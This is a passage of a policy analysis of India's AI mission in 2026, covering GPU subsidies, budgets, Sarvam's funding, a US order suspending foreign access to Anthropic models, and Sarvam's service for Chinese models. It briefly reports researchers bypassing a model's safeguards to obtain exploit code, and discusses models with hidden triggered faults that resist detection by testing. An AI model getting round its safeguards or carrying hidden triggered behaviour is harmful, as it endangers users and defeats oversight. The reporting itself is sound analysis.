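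Officials have acted more on dependence, the fourth step of the argument, than on price. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest model. Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that India then began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. In November, Business Standard reported that the government might ask critical sectors to prioritize Indian models, which is close to Raghavan's idea of a buyer of first resort, though for security reasons.

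The free offers have begun to expire, which begins to test Bal's prediction. The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, and Google's earliest Jio subscriptions run until the spring of 2027. If most users pay, switch or go back to the ordinary free versions, the offers will have been expensive advertising. If instead prices rise sharply and no Indian alternative is left, Bal will have been right about the danger, whether or not the offers legally count as dumping.

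## Who got the computing subsidies, and how much has been spent

On 17 February 2026, during the summit, Ashwini Vaishnaw promised to add 20,000 GPUs to the shared pool "in the coming weeks". Eight months later, officials were planning a round of 10,000, and one complained that Indians were using too few of the GPUs already available. Builders of foundation models had won 83% of the computing subsidies, while researchers and students had less than 1%. Much of this money had been promised but not yet paid. By early February 2026, IndiaAI had received only about 4% of the mission's five-year outlay.

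### What became of the 20,000 GPUs

The Press Information Bureau reported that the minister called the expansion the next phase of India's AI strategy. He was probably counting on the mission's fourth tender, which had begun before the summit. According to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*, nine companies qualified, three of them new to the mission. Yotta alone offered 17,000 of Nvidia's B300s, the successor to the B200, enough for 85% of the promised expansion. But the bidders warned that rising costs and short contracts made investments on this scale hard to sustain.

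The promised GPUs did not arrive within weeks, and the official total was still 38,231 in late March. IndiaAI's undated list of providers includes 6,850 more chips. Even if all of them joined the pool after the summit, the government would have added about a third of what it promised.

In October, Business Standard reported that the latest round would add 10,000 GPUs, half the number Vaishnaw announced in February. This round may be the fourth tender with new terms or a separate one.

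### Idle GPUs and a shortage at the same time

"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told the newspaper. A year earlier, in September 2025, companies had installed only about half of the promised GPUs, and Outlook Business described a "supply crunch" as more teams applied for subsidised access.

The best figures on use come from a letter that IndiaAI sent to its GPU providers. The Economic Times reported the letter, and veda.ng, a personal website that tracks the mission's finances, repeats the numbers. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, and IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users. The users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. The letter's date is unclear. The Takshashila Institution counted about twice as many in use in February 2026, 15,114, perhaps because it included GPUs that users had reserved but not switched on.

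If the letter is right, a shortage of applicants explains only part of the problem, because four in ten of the assigned GPUs were also idle. Some users may have reserved machines for longer than they needed or struggled to pay their share of the bill.

Yet two weeks after the official's complaint, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI builders had funding but could not get enough chips, memory and power. Both accounts can be true. A company that wants 500 linked H100s next week has no use for 500 L4s spread across several cities, or for H100s that a committee might grant it next month. Companies that fail the eligibility rules must rent elsewhere at commercial prices. Companies also cannot use GPUs that providers have promised but not installed.

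An earlier Business Standard analysis, based on conversations with start-up executives, researchers and cloud companies, concluded that cheap computing was an important step but unlikely to close India's gap in AI by itself. A 40% discount doesn't provide the engineers, data and customers that a start-up also needs before it can use a GPU.

### Buying GPU time five years ahead

The government's first remedy is to buy five years of GPU time in advance from the winners of the new round, instead of subsidising only the hours people use. An official said the change would give the companies a proper valuation for their GPUs and help them attract investors.

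The companies had good reason to ask for longer contracts. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and network, costs ₹30 lakh. Rented around the clock at ₹117 an hour, the lowest reserved price, it earns

₹117 × 8,760 hours ≈ ₹10.2 lakh a year,

and pays for itself in about three years, before electricity and staff. If customers use it only 22% of the time, the same GPU takes 13 years, by which time it will be worthless. Nobody would lend against that, and a place on the mission's list lasts only 36 months.

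The new terms move this risk to the state. By the earlier estimate, using 10,000 H100s for five years would cost ₹5,125 crore. The official also gave example prices of ₹168 an hour for AMD's MI300X and ₹57 for Intel's Gaudi 2. At those prices, the same amount of time on 10,000 chips would cost about ₹7,360 crore for the MI300X and ₹2,500 crore for the Gaudi 2.

How much of this the state gets back depends on use. If users go on paying 60% of the price, the net cost is

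purchase cost × (1 − 0.6 × share of hours used).

For the H100s, that is ₹2,050 crore if users take every hour, but about ₹4,450 crore if they take 22% of the hours. Under the old terms, the state would have paid only ₹451 crore at 22% use. It would now pay almost ten times as much for the same amount of research and training, and the extra money would go to companies for keeping machines available. The purchase makes sense only if officials expect demand to grow a lot, or if they plan to give the time away.

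A smaller commitment would limit the loss. The government could guarantee the companies payment for, say, half the hours and pay for the rest as people used them. It could also buy in stages, basing each purchase on how much of the last one people had used.

The other remedy applies to GPUs already in the pool. Providers may sell time on them to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. The industry asked for this so that companies could stay profitable until Indian demand grows. It costs the taxpayer nothing and is better than leaving the machines idle. One official said foreign customers would have to pay more because the L1 price "is subsidised by the government". In fact, L1 is the full price that the companies bid, and the subsidy comes off the user's bill afterwards. Still, few companies would sell at L1 if they could get more elsewhere.

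That could become a problem for Indian users. A provider with one free H100 cluster will prefer a foreign customer paying a commercial price to an Indian start-up paying ₹153 an hour. While GPUs are idle, it can serve both. If demand picks up, the mission will need a rule that gives approved Indian users priority, or the pool will shrink when more of them need it.

### Who received the money

IndiaAI's compute portal lists each grant with the recipient, the chips, the provider and the subsidy. The news site ThePrint analysed 304 approvals on the list as it stood on 8 October 2026. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report the main results. The row for other recipients shows the rest of the total.

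| Recipients | Subsidy, ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of foundation models | 1,058 | 83% |
| Government departments and state-owned companies | About 159 | 12.5% |
| Researchers, students and fellows | 10 | 0.8% |
| Others | About 48 | 3.7% |
| Total | 1,275 | 100% |

The builders' share came from 16 approvals averaging ₹66 crore each. The other 288 approvals averaged ₹75 lakh, about a ninetieth as much. According to ThePrint's headline, nine builders were among the recipients, so at least three of the mission's original 12 had no computing subsidy in these figures.

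The "others" must be mostly start-ups and small businesses that adapt models or build applications. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that such companies ran 76 of the mission's 190 approved projects, or 40%. Government bodies ran 78, and academics and students ran 36. The programme therefore supports a fairly broad range of projects, but most of its money goes to building a few models.

In mid-2025, Outlook Business put total subsidies at ₹111.85 crore. Sarvam's grant was ₹98.68 crore, or 88% of that. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (February 2026) found that over 85% of more than ₹1,100 crore had gone towards Indian generative models. It named Sarvam, BharatGen, ZenteiQ, Soket, Gnani, Gan AI and Avataar as recipients.

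The total is a little uncertain. IndiaAI's portal summary, *Number of Our Users*, put it at ₹1,325.87 crore in May 2026, about ₹51 crore more than ThePrint counted in October. IndiaAI may have cancelled or reduced some grants in between, or ThePrint may have missed some entries.

IIT Bombay says BharatGen gets ₹1,058 crore from the ministry, the same amount as the portal's total for all nine builders. The match is a coincidence, because the builders' total includes Sarvam's subsidy. The portal's figures also cannot include all of BharatGen's original ₹988.6 crore grant, because that grant and Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore add up to more than the total for all nine. Part of the grant must be for staff, data and other costs, or for computing that IndiaAI had not yet allocated.

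### Whether researchers lost out

Training a large model takes far more computing than a doctoral project, so a lopsided division is no surprise. The researchers' ₹10 crore is still very small. At the ordinary 40% rate, the subsidy on an H100 is about ₹61 an hour, so ₹10.14 crore supports

₹10.14 crore ÷ ₹61.20 ≈ 1.66 million GPU-hours,

which is 189 H100s running for a year. Sarvam alone had 4,096 for six months.

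Some researchers received only ₹18, which Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan note would buy a packet of Parle-G biscuits. An L4, one of the cheapest chips in the pool, costs ₹44.86 an hour, and 40% of that is ₹17.94, so ₹18 is the subsidy for one L4 for one hour. Either the researchers asked for an hour to try the service, or someone entered the hourly subsidy instead of the total. If such errors were common, the researchers' share is somewhat higher than 0.8%.

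Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that building foundation models is a legitimate priority. They object that most of the support goes to this work while independent researchers and smaller companies struggle to get access, and that so much is left to committees. They would judge the system by how open it is and how much room it gives early experiments, rather than by the credentials of those it selects.

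Model builders probably crowded others out in 2025, when Sarvam's allotment equalled nearly a quarter of the GPUs that companies had installed. By October 2026 there were GPUs to spare, so the eligibility rules and the users' 60% share of the bill are likelier obstacles. A student without a research grant, for example, may be unable to pay ₹92 an hour for an H100.

Removing the second obstacle would be cheap. If the state had paid the whole bill for the researchers' approved hours, it would have spent about ₹25 crore instead of ₹10 crore. The extra ₹15 crore is 1.2% of the subsidies in ThePrint's total. More researchers would then apply, which is the purpose of the change, and the cost would rise.

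### What 93 lakh GPU-hours might mean

According to NewKerala.com, Vaishnaw told Parliament in July 2026 that the mission had supported 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh GPU-hours. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* repeats the figure in August, but it is hard to reconcile with almost everything else known about the programme.

The total is 9.3 million hours. The pool could supply

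38,231 GPUs × 8,760 hours ≈ 335 million GPU-hours a year,

and 9.3 million is 2.8% of that. More strikingly, Sarvam's grant of 4,096 GPUs for six months comes to 17.7 million GPU-hours. One project out of 237 apparently received almost twice as many hours as all 237 together.

If the figure of 9.3 million hours leaves out the model builders, the other recipients' subsidies of about ₹217 crore work out to ₹233 an hour. That is more than the full price of an H100, the main training chip, which costs ₹153 an hour before any subsidy.

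The total might instead count hours of whole servers. Large users mostly rent GPUs in sets of eight, and if each hour in the total covers such a set, the real figure is about 75 million GPU-hours. That is enough to include Sarvam's usage and equals 22% of what the pool can supply in a year. The subsidy would average ₹171 per GPU-hour, which is still high but possible if many builders paid nothing and used B200s at ₹291 an hour. This explanation fits the numbers better than the first, but it can't apply to every project because many small users rent a single GPU.

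The figure might also be this low if it counts hours used, since Sarvam may have used much less than its full grant. But "sanctioned" normally means approved. The ministry could settle the question by publishing the GPU-hours granted, the GPU-hours used, and the share of each that went to builders. Until it does, the figure is a poor guide to how much computing the mission has provided, and the rupee amounts are safer.

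### Budgets and spending

The Cabinet capped the mission's spending at ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. Each year's money comes from the annual budget, which covers April to March and which the government revises partway through the year.

| Year | First budget, ₹ crore | Revised budget, ₹ crore | Spent, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by December 2025 |
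| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet revised | No figure yet |

Most of these figures appear in the Takshashila Institution article. The two first-year budget figures come from Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The December figure comes from ThePrint, which took it from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026).

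In its first full year, the mission spent 3.5% of its original budget for the year. There was little to pay for, because the providers had only just bid and the compute portal opened in the last month of the year. The low spending in the second year is harder to excuse. By December, nine months in, the mission had spent 13% of that year's original budget and a third of the revised one.

IndiaAI had received a total of ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay, by 9 February 2026, according to veda.ng's summary of an answer to Parliament. This is the most it could have spent from the mission's budget by then.

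Takshashila Institution wrote that month that the mission had "disbursed" over ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies, but the mission cannot have paid out nearly three times as much as it had received. The portal's word, "allocated", is more accurate, because IndiaAI promises a subsidy when it approves a project and pays its share as the user runs the machines. The payment comes months later, or never if the hours go unused.

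For 2026–27, MeitY asked for ₹2,000 crore for the mission and got half. The parliamentary committee called it "a matter of concern" that MeitY could not persuade the finance ministry to provide enough money at the start of the year. Business Standard reported that MeitY attributed the shortfall to having spent too little on several schemes, including this one, in the first half of 2025–26. PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* also lists the mission among MeitY's underused programmes.

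The finance ministry's position is understandable, since money that one ministry leaves unspent could have gone to another. But past spending is a bad guide to what a programme will need when it has promised large sums it has not yet paid. The ₹1,275 crore of computing subsidies alone exceeds the budget for 2026–27. Some of it was paid in earlier years and some will fall due later, so the mission may manage if the builders do not all use their computing hours at once.

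Adding the first year's spending to the revised budget for the second and the budget for the third gives ₹1,819 crore, or 17.5% of the outlay after three of the five years. To spend the rest, the government would need

(₹10,372 crore − ₹1,819 crore) ÷ 2 ≈ ₹4,276 crore

in each of the last two, more than four times the 2026–27 budget. The five-year purchase of GPU time could use up much of that, which may be part of its appeal to officials with an underspent programme. It would also bind the government until at least 2031, two years after the mission is due to end.

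Slow spending on computing has cost taxpayers little because the state has mostly paid only for what people used. It is more of a worry in the other pillars, which Takshashila Institution found did not seem to be getting much money. The answer to Parliament that veda.ng summarises lists planned amounts for each pillar but not actual spending, so nobody outside the government can say how much of the ₹1,942.50 crore for start-up finance has reached start-ups.

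### A small share of Sarvam

The state may get some of its money back from Sarvam. The Free Press Journal reported that the government was set to acquire 1–2% of the company through convertible instruments linked to its subsidised computing. The conversion was tied to a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. Veda.ng cites other press reports that the instruments are compulsorily convertible debentures. These start as debt but must convert into shares, so Sarvam would never repay them in cash.

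At that valuation, 1–2% is worth $15 million to $30 million, or ₹142 crore to ₹283 crore at the November 2026 exchange rate. Sarvam's full computing bill of ₹246.71 crore would buy 1.7% of the company, and the ₹148 crore left after the ordinary subsidy would buy 1.0%. The subsidy of ₹98.68 crore would buy 0.7%, or about 1% if the state converts at a discount of about 30% to the price that other investors paid. Early investors often get a discount, but the reported range is easier to explain if the state financed most or all of the bill.

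That would make the deal better for taxpayers than it first looked. If the state paid the whole bill and received shares of equal value, it took on risk but gave away little else, and it will benefit from any later growth. If only the subsidy converts into shares, someone else paid the remaining ₹148 crore.

The reports describe an intended stake, and in August 2026 veda.ng still could not verify the debenture contracts or the final percentage. The government has yet to publish the conversion price or any rule about when it would sell. Unless the contract gives the state special rights, a stake this small would not let it control the company or stop a sale to a foreign buyer, so it would do little for sovereignty.

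Sarvam no longer depends on public money as it did in 2025. It raised $345 million in 2026, out of $399 million for all Indian start-ups building AI for the country's languages, according to figures from the research firm Tracxn in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). Sarvam's total is 13 times its government-backed computing bill. The grant may have helped it raise this money, since investors like to see that a company has trained a large model and has the state as a customer or shareholder. The other start-ups together raised $54 million. Further public money would probably make more difference to one of them, or to a university, than to Sarvam.

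### The ₹20,000 crore

*Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that computing providers and technology companies wanted the government to double the mission's outlay to about ₹20,700 crore. A senior official replied that MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. At the time, the ministry was struggling to spend even a small part of the original outlay.

The other is the Research, Development and Innovation fund, which belongs to the Department of Science and Technology rather than to the IndiaAI Mission. The government plans to put ₹1 lakh crore (₹1 trillion) into it over six years, and the 2026–27 budget sets aside ₹20,000 crore. A central fund will make cheap long-term loans to fund managers, who will then lend to private companies at low or zero interest or buy shares in start-ups. The money is for technologies that have at least worked in a laboratory.

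AI is one of five broad areas the fund covers, alongside energy, quantum computing and robotics, biotechnology, and the digital economy. The budget does not reserve a share for AI, and the full amount may not be spent. The 2025–26 budget also gave the fund ₹20,000 crore, but the government cut that to ₹3,000 crore during the year.

Loans suit companies that expect to sell something within a few years, but they would be a poor replacement for the grants that pay for speech recordings in Santali or a public model in Bodo, because a free dataset doesn't generate revenue to repay a loan.

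### Should data have come first?

Computing has a planned budget of ₹4,563.36 crore, about 23 times the ₹199.55 crore for datasets. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that datasets should get the larger share. He says GPUs get cheaper every year, with or without India's help, because companies around the world compete to build better ones. Public money spent on GPUs therefore puts India only a few years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He adds that GPUs wear out or become obsolete, whereas a good collection of Indian speech or text stays useful, and that India's languages give it an advantage other countries lack.

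His test for a subsidy, whether the thing would happen anyway, is sensible. Companies have little incentive to collect data in small languages, which is a classic reason for the state to pay. A company that pays to record Dogri speakers has few customers to recover the money from, and once the recordings are public, rivals can use them too.

Sarvam's experience supports the same conclusion. It ran short of Indian text long before it ran short of GPUs. By the earlier estimate, its final pre-training runs used less than 4% of its grant.

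Sahdev's criticism that India is buying GPUs that will soon be scrap doesn't fit the first three rounds well, because private companies bought those GPUs and bore the loss in value, while the government paid by the hour. It fits the new five-year purchase much better. If a GPU rents for 100 in the first year and the price falls by 20% a year, renting year by year costs 100, 80, 64, 51 and 41, or 336 in total. Fixing the price at the start costs 500, so the government would overpay by almost 50%.

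Prices do not always fall, though. The shortages of chips and memory that Business Standard described in October could push rents up, and a buyer with a fixed price would then pay less than the market rate. "A few years of speed" also has value in a field that changes this quickly. An Indian team that waits until 2029 for cheap GPUs will be several generations of models behind, and the engineers who might have learned to train one will have taken other jobs.

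Developers also need GPUs to produce data by translating documents, reading scanned pages and filtering out bad text. Both Sarvam and BharatGen relied on machine-generated text. Part of the money for models also pays for data, such as the material BharatGen has been collecting from publishers and community radio stations. The ₹199.55 crore therefore understates what the mission could spend on data.

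The hardest objection to Sahdev is that open data would also help foreign companies. If India publishes a large, free collection of Odia text, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba can train on it too, with more GPUs than any Indian builder has. Their models would get better at Odia, which would help people who speak it and advance the Cabinet's goal of making AI work for India. But it may set back the goal of making AI in India, because local builders would lose one of their few advantages. The mission has not said which goal comes first. Putting users first favors funding open data, while helping Indian builders win would mean restricting who may use the data, which would leave everyone else somewhat worse off.

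The case for starting with computing was strong in 2024. India had very little computing power, buying GPU time was quick, and Indian teams could not have learned to train large models without it. Collecting data is slow and requires people who know the languages, agreements with publishers, and privacy safeguards. AIKosh, the mission's data site, had more than 3,000 datasets by July 2025, but that count doesn't measure their quality or size.

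Those reasons were much weaker by late 2026, when GPUs were idle and several builders could train models. As a rough example of what spending on data could achieve, suppose it costs ₹5 to scan, read and correct a page of an Indian-language book, and each page yields 500 tokens. Then ₹100 crore, about the size of Sarvam's subsidy, would pay for 20 crore pages, or 100 billion tokens. That is 40% as much text as the existing 251-billion-token collection, and it would be text people wrote in their own languages rather than machine translation from English. The costs are guesses, and copyright would rule out many of the books whatever the budget. But even a quarter as much text would be a useful addition for languages such as Maithili and Santali, which have so little now.

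The government could raise the datasets budget from ₹200 crore to ₹1,000 crore while still paying for GPUs. The increase would cost less than a sixth as much as five years of time on 10,000 H100s.

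## Foreign cut-offs and Chinese models: what "sovereign" came to mean by December 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days and convinced many Indians that they should not depend on AI that another government could switch off. In November, Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models on GPUs in India. A downloaded Chinese model is as safe from a remote shut-off as an Indian one, but people in India do not learn how to build the next model by running it.

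### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it to find security holes in software.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models kept working. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce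 Department had sent the letter.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same. If so, the order was an overreaction, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this.

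India had more reason to worry about how the decision was made. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore cut off every foreign user in an evening.

Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the end of the controls to 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The model came back with a stricter filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Indian programmers had no say in that change either.

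*India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported in early July that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5, but Anthropic says the government lifted the controls on both models. Either way, India still had no access, because only the original Glasswing participants did. India had also missed out in April, when Anthropic gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations, all of them American except a British government institute, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

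The episode exposed India's dependence on rented models and on American law. Moving the servers to Mumbai would not have helped, since the order applied to people regardless of where the servers were. The immediate damage was probably small, because the models were three days old and few companies could have built much on them. The June order showed that Washington was willing to cut off its allies without warning, but it is much weaker evidence of how a long cut-off from all American models would affect India.

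### A fund, a fallback and a diplomatic assurance

The reaction in India was quick. Business Today (2026) reported that Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam wrote on 14 June that people should not confuse "access with ownership". He defined sovereign AI as the ability of countries and companies to use and improve AI systems "within their own perimeters".

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, describes proposals for a fund of ₹50,000 crore a year and calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models. The fund's annual spending would be almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay for five years. The mission had received only 4% of its outlay by February, so it is hard to see how officials could have spent the larger sum well.

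Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, argue instead that India should concentrate on applications and services for businesses, according to Outlook Business. A company that builds a good application can change the model underneath it, and the application may earn more than the model would. But the company can switch only if another supplier is available, and in June an American order could have covered every American supplier.

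The government took three steps that fell short of a new policy. In one of them, Rakshit Kumar reported, citing The Economic Times, it asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. The recommendations could lead to a larger IndiaAI Mission or a separate programme.

India also sought a promise from Washington. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) gathers press reports from 25 and 26 June, when S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, asked for protection against abrupt cut-offs. The talks took place around a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains. American officials gave an assurance, which is weaker than a licence or a treaty. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for "discretionary access" and should ask for the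 same treatment as America's allies, or at least for published rules.

As a third response, MeitY fell back on other models and began using them to test critical government software for flaws. Krishnan described these models as 60–70% as capable as Mythos but did not say which models or how anyone had measured this, so the figure is a rough impression.

Even a much weaker fallback can be worth having. Suppose a bank saves ₹1 crore a day by using an American model, and expects an 18-day cut-off once every five years. Its average loss is

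18 × ₹1 crore ÷ 5 = ₹3.6 crore a year.

A fallback that preserves 65% of the savings would recover ₹2.3 crore of that. If it costs ₹50 lakh a year to keep ready, the bank should pay for it. This justifies keeping a fallback model on Indian machines, but the model does not have to be Indian. Gupta found companies already looking at the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen. She adds that those that switch may not return, since they would have to test everything again.

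### How Token Factory works

In the week of 16 November, Sarvam announced Token Factory, an inference service where Sarvam runs the models and customers pay for the tokens they use. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists seven models on the service: Sarvam's own 105B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, two versions of Z.ai's GLM 5.3, and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Five are Chinese and one is Indian.

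A developer sends a request to Sarvam's address and names a model. The service accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so software written for ChatGPT's models needs few changes. Sarvam's GPUs first process the whole prompt, many tokens at once, in a stage called prefill. They then generate the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast a GPU can calculate, and decode speed on how fast it can read the model's parameters from memory. An operator can therefore separate the two stages and run each on machines that suit it.

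A cache saves further work. Suppose a shop's chatbot starts every request with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions, followed by a customer's 100-token question. Without a cache, the GPUs process all 3,100 tokens each time. If Sarvam has stored the results for the instructions, the GPUs process only the 100 new tokens. A third component sends requests to free machines and adds capacity when demand rises.

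Sarvam said the service was already handling more than 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Kumar put India's total use at a few trillion tokens a day, most of them imported. If the total is three trillion, Sarvam's DeepSeek service accounts for about 15% of it.

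That volume explains why Sarvam wants the business. At ₹13.75 per million tokens, the average price of its own upgraded model, it would earn

450,000 million tokens × ₹13.75 ≈ ₹62 lakh a day,

or about ₹226 crore a year. Its actual income may be much lower, because Sarvam may charge less for DeepSeek and providers usually give a discount on cached text. But even half as much would pay for a lot of GPU time.

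### The dispute over Sarvam's role

The announcement came at an awkward moment. On 17 November, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Vivek Raghavan had again warned against dependence on foreign models. By 19 November, many people online were asking why the company most associated with India's AI independence was selling DeepSeek.

Kumar and Raghavan replied that selling tokens helps cover the high cost of training and that Sarvam was still building its own models. Raghavan also told Bloomberg that the chips for Token Factory were "entirely funded by private money". Kumar wrote on X that Sarvam had bought them privately and had used the mission's subsidised GPUs to train the 105B model.

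On 25 November, Krishnan said he saw no misuse of IndiaAI Mission support by Sarvam, "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience, according to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). He said AI companies needed a source of revenue, and that other start-ups had approached MeitY with similar offers.

Sarvam's account is plausible. It raised $345 million in 2026, which would buy plenty of GPUs, and its original six-month allotment has probably run out. The ministry could check, because the company that supplied the subsidised machines should have records of who used them and when, but Krishnan did not mention an audit. Kumar said in June that Sarvam had trained its models on about 3,400 H100s, while its grant was for 4,096. The other roughly 700 may have been spares or used for smaller jobs, but it would take an audit to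 confirm that. The government also expects to own a small part of Sarvam, so it has a slight interest in the new service doing well.

A better argument for the critics than misuse is that public money helped Sarvam hire a team, gain a reputation and attract investors, all of which now help it sell Chinese models. Each customer that chooses DeepSeek is also one fewer for the 105B, which needs users to improve. A company that can earn a steady income from other people's models may also lose interest in the slow, risky work of training its own.

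Sarvam's defenders can reply that customers who want DeepSeek will get it somewhere, and that India is better off if an Indian company runs it. Token Factory also introduces the 105B to developers who would never have looked for it, and they can try it by changing one line of code. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, takes an optimistic view of India's position. His article appeared on the website of Sify, which supplies GPUs to the mission.

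Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan take a position between the two camps. They call the questions about Sarvam legitimate and say that a company with public support must answer for the technology it was supposed to develop, but they put more of the blame on government policy.

I don't think the accusation of betrayal or Krishnan's reassurance is a good basis for deciding on further support. The ministry should judge Sarvam by its next model, and pay for it in stages as Sarvam completes the work.

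### What a Chinese model on Indian GPUs secures

The table compares three ways for an Indian company to get its AI.

| | American closed model, rented | Chinese open weights, run in India | Sarvam 105B, run in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off | The developer or the US government | The Indian operator or government | The Indian operator or government |
| Where users' text goes | The developer's servers, often abroad | Servers in India | Servers in India |
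| Who can adapt the weights | Only the developer | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |
| Who knows what it learned from | The developer | The developer | Sarvam |
| Who decides on the next version | An American company | A Chinese company | Sarvam |
| Who designed the chips | American companies | American companies | American companies |

A Chinese model on Indian machines would have kept working after an order like June's, because neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government can recall a file that Sarvam has already copied. Customers' text also stays in India. Raghavan said that Indians otherwise hand over their data as well as paying for tokens. Customers still have to trust Sarvam with their text, but Sarvam is subject to Indian courts.

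Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, because a model can work normally until a particular word or topic appears in the prompt, then give worse or harmful answers. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had intended this, and R1 is older than the models Sarvam sells. But an Indian ministry could not find such a fault by inspecting the weights.

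Testing helps less than one might hope. If a fault appears in one prompt out of every million, the chance that 100,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 90%.

Testers who guess the right subject will do much better. An operator can limit the harm by keeping the model off the internet and having people check its code. The risk applies to Sarvam's models as well as Chinese ones, since Sarvam trained them partly on text from models it has not named.

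Running DeepSeek also doesn't teach anyone to train a model. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, BharatGen's founding director, told Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, that India must control the data, the architecture, the training process and the values a model learns in its final training. Sarvam chose none of these for DeepSeek, though it could change some of the values by training the model further. Its engineers do learn to serve models cheaply to many users, a skill that serving any Indian model will also require.

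If Chinese developers stop publishing their weights, Token Factory's catalogue will slowly go out of date. Sarvam could switch to Gemma or another open model, so it does not depend on one country, but it still needs someone abroad to keep releasing good open models.

Token Factory therefore meets Kumar's June definition of "sovereign", because Sarvam can use and improve DeepSeek within India, but not Ramakrishnan's stricter one. Kumar has also used the word in the stricter sense, calling the 105B India's first sovereign model built from scratch. Much of the November dispute came from people using the same word for both ideas.

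### Indian models for defence and government

Officials have talked about requiring the stricter kind in sensitive work. On 9 November, unnamed officials told Business Standard that the government was likely to push for Indian models in defence, aerospace and other critical fields. It might also ask critical departments, in the states and in Delhi, to avoid foreign companies' most advanced models altogether. Some defence bodies were already developing language models for machines with no outside connection, and the government had asked them to consider the mission's models.

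The article describes what the government might do and mentions no order or draft. There is good reason for caution, because in July a media report said MeitY had told ministries not to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity models. The government's fact-checkers called the report fake and said MeitY had issued no such advice, according to Webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026).

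A rule would also have to define "foreign". Krishnan said on 25 November that the government runs open-weight models in some internal services to keep data in the country. He did not name the models. If any are Chinese or American, the government would have to replace them under a ban based on who made the model, but not under one based on where the model runs.

The right answer probably depends on the task. For summarising ordinary files, a well-tested foreign model on a government server is good enough, and an official who needs the best tool should be able to use it. For weapons or military communications, where a hidden fault could be disastrous, there is a strong case for a model whose training Indian engineers controlled, provided it can do the job. An unreliable model is also a security risk, and the 105B did poorly on long technical tasks in independent tests in April.

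### A trillion parameters

Krishnan said on the record that the government was supporting Sarvam as it worked towards its next model, which would have a trillion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the 105B. He gave no budget or date. BharatGen's grant also covers models of up to a trillion parameters, so the mission may end up paying for two models of that size.

Computing power should not be the main obstacle. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token, and its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, a similar run would take

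6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

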